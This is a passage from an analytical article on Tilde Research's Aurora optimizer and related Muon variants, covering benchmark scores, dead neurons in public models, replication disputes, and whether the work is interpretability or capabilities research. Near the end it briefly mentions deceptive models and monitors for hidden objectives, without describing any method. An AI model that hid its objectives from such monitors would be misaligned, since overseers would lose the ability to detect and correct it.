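The paper's most striking result is Aurora's 9.1-point lead over Muon on MMLU, but the two optimizers score nearly the same on the other seven tests at this size. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and the smaller models all scored about that. A model just above that level can gain many points by learning to handle the multiple-choice format. The paper gives only one score per optimizer and size, so repeated runs are needed to show whether the gap is reliable.

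The U-NorMuon scores weaken the dead-neuron explanation. U-NorMuon eliminated dead neurons in all of Tilde's settings, and at 340 million weights it lowered the validation loss from Muon's 2.591 to 2.561. But at 1.1 billion weights its average test score was slightly below Muon's. Reviving neurons evidently doesn't guarantee better scores, and something else in Aurora, perhaps its more accurate columns, may account for part of Aurora's gain.

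A test of wider layers supports the diagnosis better. Aurora's advantage over Muon in training loss grew steadily as Dewulf and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer. They would expect this if uneven rows were the problem, because wider layers have taller matrices.

They also entered Aurora in the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28. On the optimizer track, which counts training steps, Aurora by itself needed 25 fewer steps than NorMuon. Combined with Contra-Muon (another Muon variant) and lower limits on the sizes of weights and updates, it reached the target in 3,175 steps, a record as of June that may have been broken since.

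Tilde's May blog post claimed 100-fold data efficiency. It's unclear what this figure compared, but it can't have been Aurora with similar optimizers, because Aurora saved only 25 steps in a run of more than 3,000, which is less than 1%. The paper omits the claim. Its benchmark scores also differ from the blog's because the team had since found better training settings.

### Dead neurons in other people's models

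To see whether the problem exists outside Tilde, Dewulf and colleagues examined two public models that other companies had trained with Muon. They ran text through each model without changing its weights and accumulated gradients over 1,000 steps. They counted a neuron as dead if its rows had less than 1% of an equal share in both matrices and its activation was below 5% of the typical level for its layer.

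In Rnj-1, a model from Essential AI with 8.3 billion weights, about 5,600 of 524,288 neurons, or roughly 1%, met these criteria, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, which has 33.4 billion weights, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. The rest of Laguna's layers are mixtures of experts with wide matrices, and Muon automatically gives these matrices even rows. The team found that neurons in those layers were well used, as its theory predicts. The same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and code, so they weren't just neurons that activate only on certain subjects.

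The authors call these findings preliminary, because after training it is hard to tell a dead neuron from one that has settled on a stable feature. They also didn't count dead neurons in a comparable model trained with another optimizer, so they haven't shown how many are due to Muon.

Outside researchers had mixed results. In *Add Aurora optimizer for non-square matrices* (2026), John Langford added Aurora to Dion, Microsoft's collection of optimizers. He first saw signs of a modest advantage over NorMuon, but Aurora did somewhat worse in a longer test, apparently of a model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. His colleague Noah Amsel couldn't reproduce neuron death in a model of about the same size. Langford concluded that Aurora seemed to address a problem his models didn't have.

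His tests didn't exactly repeat Tilde's. Tilde's recommended learning rate didn't work for him, so he used one a fifth as large. His code also evened out wide matrices, and a reviewer noted that it approximated UVᵀ in five steps where Tilde used twelve. Amsel's model seems to have been trained on only about a billion tokens. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the number of dead neurons depends strongly on the model's size and the size of its initial weights, which could explain the disagreement. If so, Aurora fixes a problem that occurs only in some training setups.

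Others have since changed the design. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (October 2026) tested Aurora-LN, a simplified version that drops the memory of earlier row corrections and evens out every matrix along its longer side. It can outperform the standard version. The paper doesn't present Aurora-LN as new, since participants in the speedrun had already tried similar variants. Tilde had used Muon for wide matrices, so its diagnosis led to a useful method but not the best form of it.

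### Compositional Muon and Wall Attention

Tilde published another change to Muon in June 2026. *Compositional Muon (CM)*, a summary of the method, credits it to Keigwin, Yang, Pai, Yunzhe Zhang and Dewulf, apparently the same five who wrote the Aurora paper. The method starts from the fact that some matrices in a model matter only in combination. For example, attention scores depend on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, but Muon updates W_Q and W_K separately, without accounting for how much each change affects the product.

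Single numbers show the difficulty. If W_Q = 10 and W_K = 0.1, their product is 1. Adding 0.1 to W_Q raises the product by only 0.01, but adding 0.1 to W_K doubles it. Compositional Muon adjusts the size of each update according to the other matrix. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would change W_Q by 0.5 and W_K by 0.005, and either change alone moves the product by 0.05. For full matrices, the update to W_Q is

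ΔW_Q = −(η/2) msign(m_Q C_K⁻¹) C_K⁻¹

where m_Q is the momentum for W_Q, msign is Muon's operation of setting every singular value to one, and C_K = (W_KᵀW_K)^½ measures the size of W_K in each direction. The update to W_K has the same form with the roles reversed. The summary contains no test results, so it shows the reasoning behind the method but not whether it trains better models.

Less is public about Wall Attention, also from June 2026. Tilde Research keeps its code in a modified copy of flash-linear-attention, a library for new model architectures. The listing includes neither an explanation of the mechanism nor its inventors' names, so Pai's role is unconfirmed. Wall Attention can be compared with an earlier mechanism, the *Forgetting Transformer*, which adds a "forget gate" that lowers attention scores by an amount that depends on the text. It modeled long texts better than an ordinary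 transformer, the standard design for language models. Tilde also has modified copies of two libraries for reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models further after they have learned from text. This suggests that Tilde is now also interested in that later stage of training.

### Interpretability or capabilities research?

Dewulf and colleagues write that Aurora fixes a fault they "first observed empirically and then understood mechanistically", and they want more optimizers to come from watching real training instead of from theory alone. On this view, diagnosing a network's failures is an application of interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues' definition partly supports this, since they count the ability to improve a network as one sign of understanding it.

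But Aurora required a fairly limited understanding of the network. The team measured how much each neuron was learning and how active it was, and didn't need to know what any neuron computed or why the model gave a particular answer. This work is closer to learning dynamics, which Pai had studied at Stanford, than to the search for features with SAEs. Aurora shows that looking inside a network can help engineers build a better one, but not that the more ambitious work of explaining what its parts compute can do the same.

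The opposing view is that such work is capabilities research, which makes models more powerful without directly making them safer. The pragmatic approach of Neel Nanda and his colleagues gives this view some support, although they weren't writing about Tilde. They want research to matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and Aurora would be hard to justify by that standard because the paper reports test scores and training speed and doesn't discuss safety. A developer could use the optimizer just as easily to train a deceptive model as an honest one. The monitors in Pai's student papers were meant to reveal hidden objectives, which finding dead neurons doesn't do.

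Tilde could reply that the skills carry over, and that a company that can trace a training fault to particular neurons is better able to trace a dangerous behavior, but it hasn't yet published a result showing this. As a student, Pai listed AI safety among his interests, but he doesn't appear to have said publicly how the optimizers contribute to it.
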